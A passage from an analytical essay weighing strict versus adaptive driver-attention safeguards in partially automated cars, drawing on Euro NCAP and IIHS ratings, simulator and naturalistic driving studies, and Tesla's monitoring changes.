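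Under the 2025 version of Euro NCAP's test procedure, a 2-second look at the road restarts the count of short glances. Under the July 2026 version, makers declare their own restart time and testers check the car against it. The protocol still defines the restart as a look long enough for the driver to take in the road situation fully, so a fifth of a second, as in Ford's system, ought to fail. But it is harder to predict how strictly Euro NCAP will enforce that wording than it would be with a fixed number.

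Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) caps the credit a car can earn for steering and speed control at its score for keeping the driver engaged. A system that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets only 60 for assistance. A system that does more for the driver therefore needs stronger safeguards to earn full credit. NHTSA found that Autopilot lacked this balance between assistance and safeguards. The protocol also awards points for calling a system an "assistant" but not for calling it a "pilot."

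### How cars have scored at IIHS

IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems "poor" in March 2024, and those ratings are still the only full set. In January 2026 the IIHS ratings page listed the same 14 systems with the same results, and the newest cars on it were 2024 models. The institute had said in 2024 that it expected rapid improvement, and some makers may well have improved their systems since then through software updates. The Tesla versions it rated date from before the December 2023 recall, so the ratings don't show whether that remedy worked.

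IIHS bases its overall ratings on total penalty points across seven categories, so the ratings alone leave out some useful detail. A total of up to 9 is "good", up to 29 "acceptable", up to 49 "marginal", and anything higher "poor". By this arithmetic, Lexus Teammate, the only "acceptable" system, has 21 points. GM's Super Cruise has 46. It was the only system with all three emergency measures, including the lockout, but it rated "poor" for driver monitoring. Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 has 50, one point too many for "marginal".

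Ford's BlueCruise has 73 points, and 50 of those come from the safety features category, which covers whether the system can run with seat belts undone or with emergency braking or lane-departure protection switched off. Without those 50, BlueCruise would have had 23 points and an "acceptable" rating, close behind Lexus. Its attention reminders earned a "good" rating.

That "good" came from an IIHS test in which the driver looks down and keeps looking down, whereas the San Antonio driver kept restarting Ford's timer with brief glances at the road. Inattention varies in more than one way, much as body size does in Daniels's measurements of airmen. A safeguard that handles the longest possible look away may still fail in the milder and more common case of a driver who takes many short ones. Designing for the least vigilant driver therefore requires several test cases, and the worst-looking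 one may not be the most dangerous.

### How far down the range the duty runs

One objection is that no design can stop every misuser, because someone determined enough will find a way around any sensor. If makers must design for the worst driver they can imagine, they will keep adding restrictions that annoy everyone and still fail to stop that driver.

This argument is too weak to count against strict safeguards in general. Engineers judge a guardrail by how many crashes it makes less severe, even though it can't stop every vehicle at every speed. A limit on cruising speed should be judged the same way. Many drivers who misuse these systems aren't determined to do so. They reach for a phone because the car allows it, and a modest obstacle may be enough to change what they do.

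The objection is stronger against a literal reading of the position. The least vigilant driver is asleep, and the only Level 2 system that is safe with a sleeping driver is one that stops the car. A maker that had to guarantee that driver's safety could not sell partial automation at all. The NTSB and IIHS ask only for a system that detects the problem and responds in time to reduce the harm. A sleeping driver is usually even more dangerous in an ordinary car, so the fair comparison is with the same driver in the same car without the feature.

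US law offers a more workable boundary by distinguishing ordinary abuse from unforeseeable abuse. Ordinary abuse is what a significant number of owners will do, whatever the manual tells them. Texting and drowsiness clearly qualify, and so, uncomfortably for makers, does drunk driving, which happens every night. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel probably qualifies too, because it is inexpensive and so well known that IIHS built a test around it. A device that one owner builds in a garage to defeat the camera would not qualify. If a shop then sold thousands of them, the maker could no longer claim that it hadn't foreseen their use, and its duty would grow accordingly.

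This boundary depends on how common a kind of misuse is and ignores how much each safeguard burdens attentive drivers. That burden matters most for attention reminders. Emergency braking should stay on for every driver, and the feature should be confined to suitable roads and capped in speed where the sensors are weak. These measures protect strangers from the worst drivers and burden the rest little, even if some resent the speed cap. A rule that everyone must look at the road every three seconds, because a few people would otherwise look away for thirty, is much harder to justify on the same grounds. Supporters of the strict position can reply that the strangers in other cars have no say in how much annoyance is too much. That is true, but a maker does not have to give every driver the alerts that suit the worst one if the car can tell them apart.

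## The case for adjusting safeguards to each driver

An adaptive safeguard gives few alerts to a driver who has watched the road steadily for an hour, and an early, loud alert to one whose eyelids are drooping. Its value depends on how accurately the car can distinguish attentive drivers from inattentive ones, and on whether the safeguard should ever be less strict than a uniform one.

### From measurement to alert

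An adaptive safeguard uses sensors to measure signs such as gaze direction, eyelid closure and hand contact. Software compares these measurements with a baseline, the values it expects from an attentive driver. The baseline may come from many people or from the same driver's earlier trips, which helps when someone's eyelids naturally open less widely than most. The software uses the difference to estimate readiness, the chance that the driver could take over in time if the car made a mistake. It then changes the threshold for an alert or the alert's strength. For example, it might allow a sleepy driver to look away for two seconds instead of five, or start with a sound instead of an icon. The software on the Teslas in the month-long study could already skip the silent early stages of its alert sequence.

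Estimating readiness is the hardest of these steps because nobody can observe it directly. Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024), in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, define it by whether the driver would avoid a crash. Their model treats a takeover as gathering evidence until there is enough to act on. A driver starts with readiness R, a weighted sum of measurements such as blink speed and how widely the gaze wanders. At each time step the driver gains a random amount of evidence, with mean μ and variance σ², and brakes or steers once the total reaches 1. In a harder situation μ is smaller, so evidence builds up more slowly.

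The model then gives a minimum readiness for each situation. After t steps, the evidence gained follows a normal distribution with mean tμ and variance tσ². For 99 drivers in 100 to act within t steps, readiness R must be at least 1 − (tμ − 2.33σ√t). For example, if 99 in 100 would gather at least 0.6 in the time available, the driver must start with a readiness of at least 0.4. The 99 per cent comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and is much stricter than the 85 per cent in NHTSA's guidelines for radios and navigation systems.

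The researchers tried the Leeds model on existing data from 28 people in a driving simulator. Each person twice spent 100 seconds in a hands-free car while doing a memory task, and then a car ahead braked hard, leaving three seconds to react. The fitted model predicted 88.5 per cent of outcomes correctly. However, crashes were rare, and a model that always predicted "no crash" would have scored about 85 per cent (calculated from the published counts). The Leeds model rated the driver as ready before 4,512 of the 8,233 simulated crashes, which is more than half. The researchers also scored the model on the same trials they had fitted it to.

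They present it as a proof of concept that cannot run in real time and needs a new fit for every situation. Seeing Machines, a company that sells driver monitoring technology, funded the work. The work's main value so far is showing how a maker could set a threshold from crash outcomes instead of choosing a round number of seconds.

### Why one threshold cannot suit everyone

The main argument for adaptation is based on how often each driver is inattentive (the base rate). Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of lapses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of attentive moments. The table shows the results for two drivers over 10,000 moments of driving.

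| Over 10,000 moments | Driver inattentive 2% of the time | Driver inattentive 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive moments | 200 | 3,000 |
| Lapses caught | 190 | 2,850 |
| Lapses missed | 10 | 150 |
| False alarms | 196 | 140 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 51% | 5% |

Both drivers have the same sensor and settings, but the careful driver has 9,800 attentive moments in which the monitor can give a false alert and only 200 lapses for it to catch. So about half of that driver's alerts are false, and people tend to stop trusting an alarm that is wrong that often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The inattentive driver has good reason to trust nearly every alert.

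The two drivers would therefore benefit from different thresholds. Suppose the monitor gives each moment an inattention score, and the scores for attentive and inattentive moments follow normal curves of equal width. Raising the careful driver's threshold until 0.5 per cent of attentive moments draw an alert cuts false alarms from 196 to 49 but increases missed lapses from 10 to 26. Lowering the inattentive driver's threshold until 5 per cent of attentive moments draw an alert cuts missed lapses from 150 to 60 but increases false alarms from 140 to 350.

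These figures support tightening much more strongly than relaxing. Relaxing the careful driver's threshold prevents about nine false alarms for each extra lapse it misses, so it is worthwhile only if a missed lapse is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Tightening the inattentive driver's threshold adds two to three false alarms for each extra lapse it catches. Since a missed lapse can kill a stranger and a false alarm usually annoys one person, most people would accept tightening and many would reject relaxing.

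The cry-wolf effect complicates this, because a driver who ignores alerts also misses the true ones. The calculation also treats each moment separately, but one long look at a phone spans many moments, so a monitor has several chances to catch it.

### The driver's present state

Adapting to the driver's current state is the least controversial kind of adaptation, and Euro NCAP now rewards it. Its driver-engagement protocol defines a "high sensitivity mode", in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's condition. For its highest ratings, Euro NCAP requires assistance systems to adjust their sensitivity to the driver's state. Testers can check this because the test procedure records separately when collision warning or braking starts for attentive and inattentive drivers. An earlier warning of a real collision also bothers attentive drivers less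 than an extra reminder to look up.

This approach needs a monitor that can recognise the driver's state, and people differ in how their bodies show it. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, tested this with four men driving a partially automated Toyota Prius on public highways. Each wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. A co-pilot took them through 16 situations, including looking aside, taking their hands off the wheel and dealing with an unexpected event. The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows, labelled each with one of four levels of awareness and trained software to recognise the level.

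Models trained on a driver's own data identified the driver's level of awareness correctly 92.68 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on the other three drivers were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among the four levels. These general models recognised the lowest level of awareness in 96 per cent of one man's windows but only 49 per cent of another's, so a uniform monitor of this kind would protect some drivers far better than others.

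The 92.68 per cent is probably too high. Each window started 3 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of data, and the researchers assigned them at random to training and testing. A model could score well by matching test windows to nearly identical training windows. Each man took part in only one session, so the experiment did not test whether a personal model still works on another day, when the driver may be ill or short of sleep. Heart rate and sweating also probably vary more from person to person than glance direction does, so the results are weak evidence that a camera needs personal settings.

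Another problem with personal baselines is that the software may treat whatever a driver usually does as normal. The car would then alert someone who spends 30 per cent of each trip on a phone only when he is even worse than usual. Designers can avoid this by letting the software learn what each driver's signals look like while applying the same standard of attention to everyone. The software can reasonably adapt to a driver's eyelid opening, seating position and resting heart rate, but it should not adapt to the share of time he normally watches the road. The Leeds model follows this rule, since its threshold is a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the crash, whatever the driver's habits.

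A car that correctly recognises sleepiness can still respond badly to it. Tesla's drowsiness warning looks for yawns, blinks and drifting during manual driving above about 40 mph, once the trip has lasted at least 10 minutes. Teslarati's *Tesla Cabin Camera gets an incredible new feature for added driver safety* reports that the message suggests pulling over to rest or turning on Full Self-Driving. Tiền Phong's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* reports that US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in a letter to the transportation secretary that such messages could encourage tired drivers to use the feature. He wrote after NBC News found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas.

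A tired person who is going to keep driving anyway may be better off in a car that holds its lane for the few miles to the next exit, provided they stay awake. That could be a defense of the message, but it fails if the driver falls asleep. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, offer a simple calculation that shows why. They add the share of the driver's capacity that is missing to the share of full automation that the car lacks, then subtract 1. If the result is positive, the driver and the car together cannot do the whole job. A sleeping driver's missing share is 1, so the result is positive in any car that is not fully self-driving. The framework is purely theoretical, and the researchers acknowledge that its quantities can only be estimated.

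### The road and the traffic

Looking away for three seconds is less dangerous on an empty straight road than beside a merging lorry. Halin and colleagues suggest that leaving more to the car may not raise the risk much when the surroundings are simple, though they say that how to measure a scene's complexity is still an open question. On this view, a monitor's limit on how long a driver can look away should depend on the circumstances.

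Earlier simulator studies had tried helping drivers only when they needed it. In one trial, steering support that came on only for particular events avoided the complacency that followed from continuous support. In a 2018 trial, automation that took over from distracted drivers had benefits, but the researchers also reported distrust and overreliance. At Delft University of Technology, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) built on this work in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* by also taking the state of the road into account.

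Researchers randomly assigned 91 students to seven versions of a drive lasting under three minutes. All did a memory task on a laptop beside the screen. In four versions the student drove, and automation took over as a backup when the student was distracted, steering to the middle of the lane and gradually slowing the car. In two of these, the backup started after the student had looked away for 3 seconds, longer than intended because of a software error. The other two also required a predicted collision within about 5 seconds or a predicted departure from the road within about 1 second.

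Adding the road condition to the trigger cut the share of time under automated control from 56 to 17 per cent. Students looked away for about as long and spent about as little time off the road with either trigger. Among those who could see when automated control was on, satisfaction rose from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers concluded that using context reduced unnecessary interventions without harming safety.

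The collision counts do not fit that conclusion well. Each drive included a fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle, and the researchers had programmed the automation to drive into both. Students hit them in 33 of 50 encounters when the backup used context, and in 12 of 52 when it relied on gaze alone. Students driving without automation hit nothing in 24 encounters. The researchers attributed most of the collisions to the experiment's design. In 19 cases the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back, and in 18 the software malfunctioned. Even if that is right, it does not explain why the context versions had nearly three times the collision rate. The study is good evidence that context makes a monitor less annoying, but it does not provide evidence that drivers are as safe as they are with gaze alone.

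In September 2026 Tesla began selling a feature similar to the Delft backup. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that Automatic Collision Evasion turns on Full Self-Driving without the driver's request when a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it. It also does so when the driver appears inattentive, perhaps while reaching into the back seat, or seems to have switched Full Self-Driving off by accident. The accelerator stops responding during the manoeuvre, and the driver has to steer firmly to regain control. The Delft students' difficulty in taking back control suggests that this step needs careful testing. Phonandroid's *Cette nouvelle fonction des Tesla surveille les conducteurs distraits* (2026) notes that Tesla has not said how often it expects the system to intervene or how it handles false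 alarms.

Tesla has also used traffic as a reason to ask less of drivers. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, chief executive Elon Musk said that the company was close to letting people text while driving and that the car was "a little strict" about eyes on the road. On 4 December, when someone on X asked whether Full Self-Driving version 14.2.1 allowed texting, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Fortune (2025) reported his answer and safety experts' view that texting at the wheel is illegal. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) pointed out that Tesla was not accepting liability for what happened while drivers texted.

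Test drives support Musk's claim that the software responds differently depending on traffic, but they leave the rule unclear. In Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive* (2025), the car let the driver use a phone without alerts in some conditions but alerted him to watch the road in heavy traffic. A later Teslarati article gave stop-and-go traffic as an example of the low-risk situations in which Musk wanted to allow texting. Congestion could reasonably count as high or low risk, since there are more cars to hit but they are moving slowly. A driver who doesn't know how the software classifies congestion cannot know when it is still monitoring their attention.

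Strictness also varies with the speed profile that the driver chooses. Full Self-Driving has five, from Sloth, which stays at or below the speed limit, to Mad Max, the fastest. When Teslarati (2026) tested version 14.3.3 in June, the reporter scrolled through a phone for about 80 seconds in the Standard profile without an alert. In the faster Hurry profile, the first alert came about 31 seconds after the reporter touched the centre screen, and Mad Max was stricter still. Asking more of drivers who choose to go faster makes sense, but UN Regulation 171 requires a warning after five seconds of looking away, and a car at 70 mph travels about a mile and a half in 80 seconds.

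Tesla's release notes, however, described the monitoring in that version as more sensitive and accurate, with better eye tracking, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). The Miami Herald had passed on owners' reports that monitoring was more relaxed, especially in Standard. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a better sensor can work with a looser threshold. A year earlier, Tesla had made version 13.2.9 less sensitive to brief glances without mentioning it in the release notes, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. Owners noticed the change, and Tesla's head of Autopilot software confirmed it, calling it "much needed".

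A more basic weakness of relaxing alerts in light traffic is that the car judges traffic with the same sensors whose mistakes the driver is supposed to catch. Ford's sensors were unreliable at detecting stationary cars at night, so a rule that relaxed alerts whenever the road looked clear could have relaxed them just before either BlueCruise crash. Drivers who know the rule may also look away more, which is why the Delft researchers tried hiding the backup's status. They found no difference in behaviour, though a drive of under three minutes is unlikely to reveal one.

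### The driver's record

A record of a driver's past behaviour could give the software the base rate that the earlier calculation needs. The monitor records only how often it flags the driver as inattentive, but the software can estimate the true rate from that figure. With the same error rates as before, the flagged share r equals 0.95p + 0.02(1 − p), where p is the true inattentive share, so p = (r − 0.02)/0.93. A driver flagged in 3.86 per cent of moments is therefore inattentive about 2 per cent of the time.

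The estimate is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. If glasses or unusual eyelids made the monitor wrongly flag 4 per cent of a careful driver's attentive moments instead of 2, the formula would put that driver's inattention at about 4 per cent, twice its true value. The software would then tighten the settings for someone who had done nothing wrong. The estimate can also be too low, because a tolerant monitor records very little inattention.

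Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence for regulatory exemptions, covers 513 million lane changes made by Full Self-Driving in North America. Drivers received a monitoring warning in the 7 seconds before 2.5 per cent of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6 per cent. Tesla concludes that drivers were highly attentive, but warnings would also be rare if the monitor let inattentive drivers go unwarned, as a Tesla that tolerates 80 seconds of phone use does.

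A record can also reward the wrong behaviour. Version 14.3.3 added an "intervention streak counter" that, according to Teslarati, rewards consistent use. A driver who goes a long time without intervening may be watching closely and have no reason to step in, or may not be watching at all.

A car has no record of how a new driver behaves, and building one takes time. The smallest set of recordings in the wristband experiment came to roughly 40 minutes of driving, and a customer may not drive a hire car for that long. But a car can start new drivers on its standard settings and adjust later, as Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues propose, so the lack of a record is a weak objection as long as the standard settings are safe.

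Shared cars are harder, because the system may apply a careful parent's record to a careless son. In the wristband experiment, models trained on one man and tested on another were right only 41 to 64 per cent of the time. Tesla stores the chosen speed profile with the driver profile, so a person who drives under someone else's driver profile also gets the strictness that goes with that speed profile.

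Identifying the person at the wheel would solve this but reduce privacy somewhat. According to Teslarati, Tesla processes cabin images inside the car, receives them only if the owner allows it, and does not use facial recognition to identify drivers for the drowsiness warning. A personal record would need something like facial recognition, or a key or phone as a substitute. Physiological data is even more sensitive. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues did not publish their raw recordings because they could not fully anonymise them. Keeping the record in the car would limit the privacy risk, but the maker would learn less about how its customers misuse the feature.

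These objections apply mainly to safeguards that use a driver's record. A safeguard that responds only to what the driver is doing now does not need that history, so it is easier to defend on privacy grounds and works no worse for a new driver or in a borrowed car. Suspending the feature because of a driver's record raises further questions of fairness, which belong with the question of whether to refuse the feature at all.

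### Tightening and relaxing

A safeguard that only tightens applies the same minimum requirements to every driver on every trip, and alerts sooner when the driver seems sleepy, the road becomes difficult or the driver's record is poor. One that also relaxes can, when conditions look good, allow a driver more time before an alert than those requirements permit.

A car that only tightens its safeguards will sometimes mistake an alert driver for a sleepy one and give unnecessary alerts. A car that relaxes them will sometimes mistake a sleepy driver for an alert one and give fewer alerts to someone who needs them, which also puts other people on the road at risk. Given how many crashes the Leeds model missed, software that estimates readiness is not yet accurate enough to justify relaxing safeguards.

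Relaxing safeguards because of a good record is especially risky for someone like the nurse driving home after a double shift. If her careful driving had earned her longer gaps between alerts, the system would give her the least help on the night she needed the most. Other people can be hurt too. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators have not independently confirmed this. Nothing suggests that he had earned any leniency, but a driver with a clean record can also fall asleep.

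The best argument for relaxing safeguards for careful drivers is that a strict minimum still gives them many false alarms. A designer can reduce that burden while keeping the minimum. If a driver appears attentive, the first alert can come at the usual time as a silent icon and disappear after one look at the road. If a driver appears sleepy, it can come earlier and with a sound. Varying the strength of the alert does less harm when the software misjudges a driver than relaxing the minimum would, because even the mildest response is still an alert.

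Euro NCAP allows cars to suppress warnings once a driver has acknowledged one. This approach relaxes the reminders but tightens the response to an actual hazard, which is a reasonable trade only if the car can detect the hazard.

Tesla's tolerance of phone use in light traffic goes further, because it relaxes the reminders themselves. Musk said in November 2025 that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics before allowing texting, and it is right to check them first. Tesla would need to compare the crash rates of similar cars on similar roads with and without the looser alerts. Without that comparison, a carmaker has good evidence that drivers like leniency but very little evidence of how it affects people in other cars.

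## Whether a few drivers cause most of the danger

The three positions depend on different assumptions about how much drivers vary. A safeguard set for the ordinary driver makes sense if nearly everyone lapses about equally often, because it then covers most of the inattention. If a small group produces most of the lapses, that safeguard misses most of them, and the case for strict or adaptive safeguards is much stronger. Adapting to a driver's record also requires that the people who lapse most in one month continue to lapse most in the next.

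### How much a small group can account for

Suppose 5 per cent of drivers lapse k times as often as everyone else, and everyone drives the same distance. The small group's share of all lapses is 0.05k / (0.05k + 0.95). The last column of the table is calculated for a mild safeguard that prevents 80 per cent of ordinary drivers' lapses and none of the small group's.

| How often the worst 5% lapse, compared with the rest | Their share of all lapses | Lapses the mild safeguard prevents |
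|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 5% | 76% |
| 5 times as often | 21% | 63% |
| 10 times as often | 34% | 52% |
| 20 times as often | 51% | 39% |

If the worst 5 per cent of drivers lapse at five times the ordinary rate, the mild safeguard still prevents most of the lapses it would prevent if all drivers were alike. If they lapse at twenty times the ordinary rate, it prevents well under half of all lapses. Even then, ordinary drivers produce almost half of the lapses, so a safeguard that worked only on the worst 5 per cent would also fail to prevent a large share of them.

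No driver can be inattentive for more than the whole trip, which limits how much worse than the rest a driver can be. If ordinary drivers are inattentive for 2 per cent of a trip, a driver can be twenty times worse, at 40 per cent. Once ordinary drivers reach 10 per cent, nobody can be more than ten times worse, and the worst 5 per cent of drivers can account for at most 34 per cent of all inattentive time. Partial automation may therefore make lapses less concentrated in a few drivers by making ordinary drivers less attentive.

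### Why crashes need not follow the count of lapses

A lapse leads to a crash only if a hazard begins during it and the driver looks back too late. Suppose hazards begin at random and a driver can still avoid one by looking back within 1.5 seconds of its start. A look away of L seconds then contains L − 1.5 seconds in which a new hazard would lead to a crash. That is 0.5 seconds for a 2-second look and 3.5 seconds, seven times as much, for a 5-second look. Ten 2-second looks and four 5-second looks both total 20 seconds, but the four long looks together are nearly three times as dangerous.

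A few drivers can cause a larger share of the danger than of the lapses. If the worst 5 per cent lapse five times as often as the rest, and look away for 5 seconds at a time instead of 2, they cause 21 per cent of the lapses and 65 per cent of the danger. Their share of the danger can also be smaller. If the worst 5 per cent lapse twenty times as often as the rest, but only on roads where hazards are a quarter as common, they cause 51 per cent of the lapses and 21 per cent of the danger.

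The 1.5 seconds is an assumption, and real drivers also need time to recover after they look back. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which hazards appeared only after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and collided more often. After looks of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not collide. Participants were driving manually, so a driver who has also handed over the steering may do worse.

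How long drivers look at the road between glances matters too. In one laboratory experiment that the NTSB describes, hazards appeared in only 1 per cent of the road scenes, and people who saw each scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. A stopped car on a fast road is also rare. Several short glances at a screen, separated by looks at the road too brief to take anything in, can therefore be as dangerous as one long glance, as they probably were in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash. A count of glances longer than 2 seconds would not include any of these short glances.

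### Drivers under observation in manual cars

The older evidence on how concentrated the danger is among drivers comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record months of everyday driving. One of the first large ones, the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, recorded mostly urban drivers for about a year. In *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2009) counted the crashes and near-crashes in which each of 101 drivers was at least partly at fault.

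| Group | Drivers | Crashes and near-crashes per million miles | Share of events if all drove equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39 | 63 | 4% |
| Moderately safe | 47 | 460 | 39% |
| Unsafe | 15 | 2,113 | 57% |

The last column, calculated from the group averages, shows that 15 per cent of the drivers had more than half of the events. Most of these events were near-crashes, with full data on 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. Crashes included any contact, even a hard knock against a kerb.

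The share also depends on where researchers set the cutoff for high risk. A cluster analysis of the 100-Car drivers put about 6 per cent in a high-risk group, with 3.95 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles, 12 per cent in a middle group with 1.75, and 84 per cent in a low-risk group with 0.39. If all drivers covered the same distance, the high-risk group would account for about 31 per cent of events and the low-risk group for about 42 per cent.

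Truck drivers show a similar pattern. *Identifying high-risk commercial truck drivers using a naturalistic approach* sorted 200 of them by their rate of safety-critical events. The risky group had 50.3 per cent of the events but drove 7.1 per cent of the miles. Its rate per mile was about 13 times that of the other drivers, in the upper part of the range in the first table.

Some of this concentration would appear even if every driver were equally careful. If a thousand identical drivers each averaged one near-crash a year, about 22 per cent of them would have all the near-crashes in any three months. To tell whether those drivers were careless or just unlucky, researchers need to follow the same people into a second period.

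Engström, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics*, analysed 1,809 drivers from SHRP 2, a large US naturalistic driving study. In the first three months, 25 per cent of the drivers accounted for 80 per cent of the total rate of crashes and near-crashes. Only 40 per cent of that group were still high-risk in the next three months. That was more than twice the 18 per cent of other drivers who became high-risk, so the difference between drivers was real. But 57 per cent of the high-risk drivers in the second period had been low-risk in the first (calculated from their table).

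Many of the drivers who are dangerous in a given season therefore have an unremarkable record, and safeguards that rely on driving records may miss them. Engström and colleagues attribute the movement between groups partly to things that change from day to day, such as illness, sleepiness and mood, and partly to the road and traffic. Age, personality, past violations and driving style predicted fairly well who would have a crash or near-crash, but were less successful at predicting crashes alone.

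Some drivers seem to stay dangerous. *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers* (Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2013) followed teenagers for 18 months. A middle group improved from 8.8 crashes and near-crashes per 10,000 km in the first quarter to 0.8 in the fourth, though its rate rose to 3.2 in the fifth. The high-risk group did not improve. Personality tests did not distinguish the groups, so a manufacturer could not have used a questionnaire to identify the high-risk teenagers.

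These studies are about manual driving, and partial automation changes which habits are dangerous. In the 100-Car data, the most common risky behaviours were hard braking, inattention, and driving too close to other vehicles. A Level 2 system keeps its distance from the car ahead and usually brakes smoothly, which removes some of the danger of tailgating. It does not reduce inattention and probably increases it. The riskiest driver in a manual car may not be the riskiest in a car that steers itself. The studies support the idea that risk differs severalfold between drivers, but they are weak evidence for any particular figure in the first table.

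### A month with a Volvo

The best direct evidence on partial automation comes from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty-nine volunteers around Boston each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel. The researchers used video to measure how often the volunteers handled phones, food, car controls and other objects while driving on highways.

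Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study without the researchers asking, so the researchers split the volunteers by software version. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the steering active on more stretches of road. Group C drove after the second, which added alerts that turned from amber to red with increasingly urgent tones. The figures below cover all of the volunteers' highway driving above 25 mph, whether the system was on or off.

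| Share of driving time | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Eating or drinking | 4.7% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| All tasks using eyes and hands | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

All three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. Groups A and B were distracted more in the second half of the month than in the first, while group C was distracted from the start and stayed that way. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), group C was distracted for more than 30 per cent of its time with the system on, despite having the most insistent alerts.

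The researchers did not sort drivers by vigilance, so group C was not necessarily the least vigilant. They had changed their recruitment to find people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week. They had also changed the training, which stressed the system's limits for groups A and B and its benefits for group C. Either change could explain the difference, and so could the software. Reagan told IIHS that the team couldn't say for sure whether the updates were responsible.

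One or two people could also have produced much of the gap. Holding a phone accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between group C and either of the others. If one of nine drivers held a phone half the time, and all drove equally far, that person alone would raise the group's average by more than 5 percentage points. Group C did include one driver who several times drove for over 20 seconds at more than 55 mph with the automated steering off and no hands on the wheel, occasionally nudging it with a leg.

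Fairly attentive drivers in Groups A and B became less attentive as they got used to the system, a change that a fixed division between good and bad drivers leaves out. The effect was stronger in an earlier study of ten Volvo drivers. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement. A small amount of a rare behaviour can produce a ratio as large as 17, and drivers in the later study had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 per cent of the time.

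If ordinary drivers slip in this way, the worst drivers' share of inattentive time falls while the total rises. Suppose ordinary drivers go from being inattentive 2 per cent of the time to 6 per cent, and the worst 5 per cent of drivers go from 40 per cent to 50 per cent. The worst group's share drops from 51 to 30 per cent, yet the total more than doubles. A designer who looked only at the share would conclude that the worst drivers had become less of a concern, even though they were inattentive more often than before.

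### What owners say they are comfortable with

A larger sample suggests that relaxed attitudes are common among owners of at least some makes. IIHS surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53 per cent of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan and Infiniti ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, describe these owners as comfortable not having to watch the road.

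If the survey answers are a fair guide to behaviour, "a few bad drivers" could describe the ProPILOT owners but not the Super Cruise owners, most of whom seem to have felt no need to watch the road in 2022. But people who are comfortable looking away may still seldom do it, and Super Cruise also tracked the driver's gaze, which limited how far its owners could act on that attitude.

The owners were also generally older than the unsafe drivers in the 100-Car naturalistic study, who averaged 27. Most of the Super Cruise owners were over 50, and only a quarter of the Autopilot owners were under 35. Young drivers who crash a lot in manual cars may be uncommon among buyers of expensive cars with partial automation.

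About 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart. Some had confused a brief interruption with a lockout, so the true figure is lower, but lockouts still look common. In the month-long Tesla study, one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. These findings can both be true, because over a year or two of ownership many people may be locked out once and a few repeatedly. The evidence as a whole fits fairly well with mild inattention being widespread and the most extreme kind being concentrated in a few drivers, but the samples of observed drivers are tiny.

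### What US crash reports cannot show

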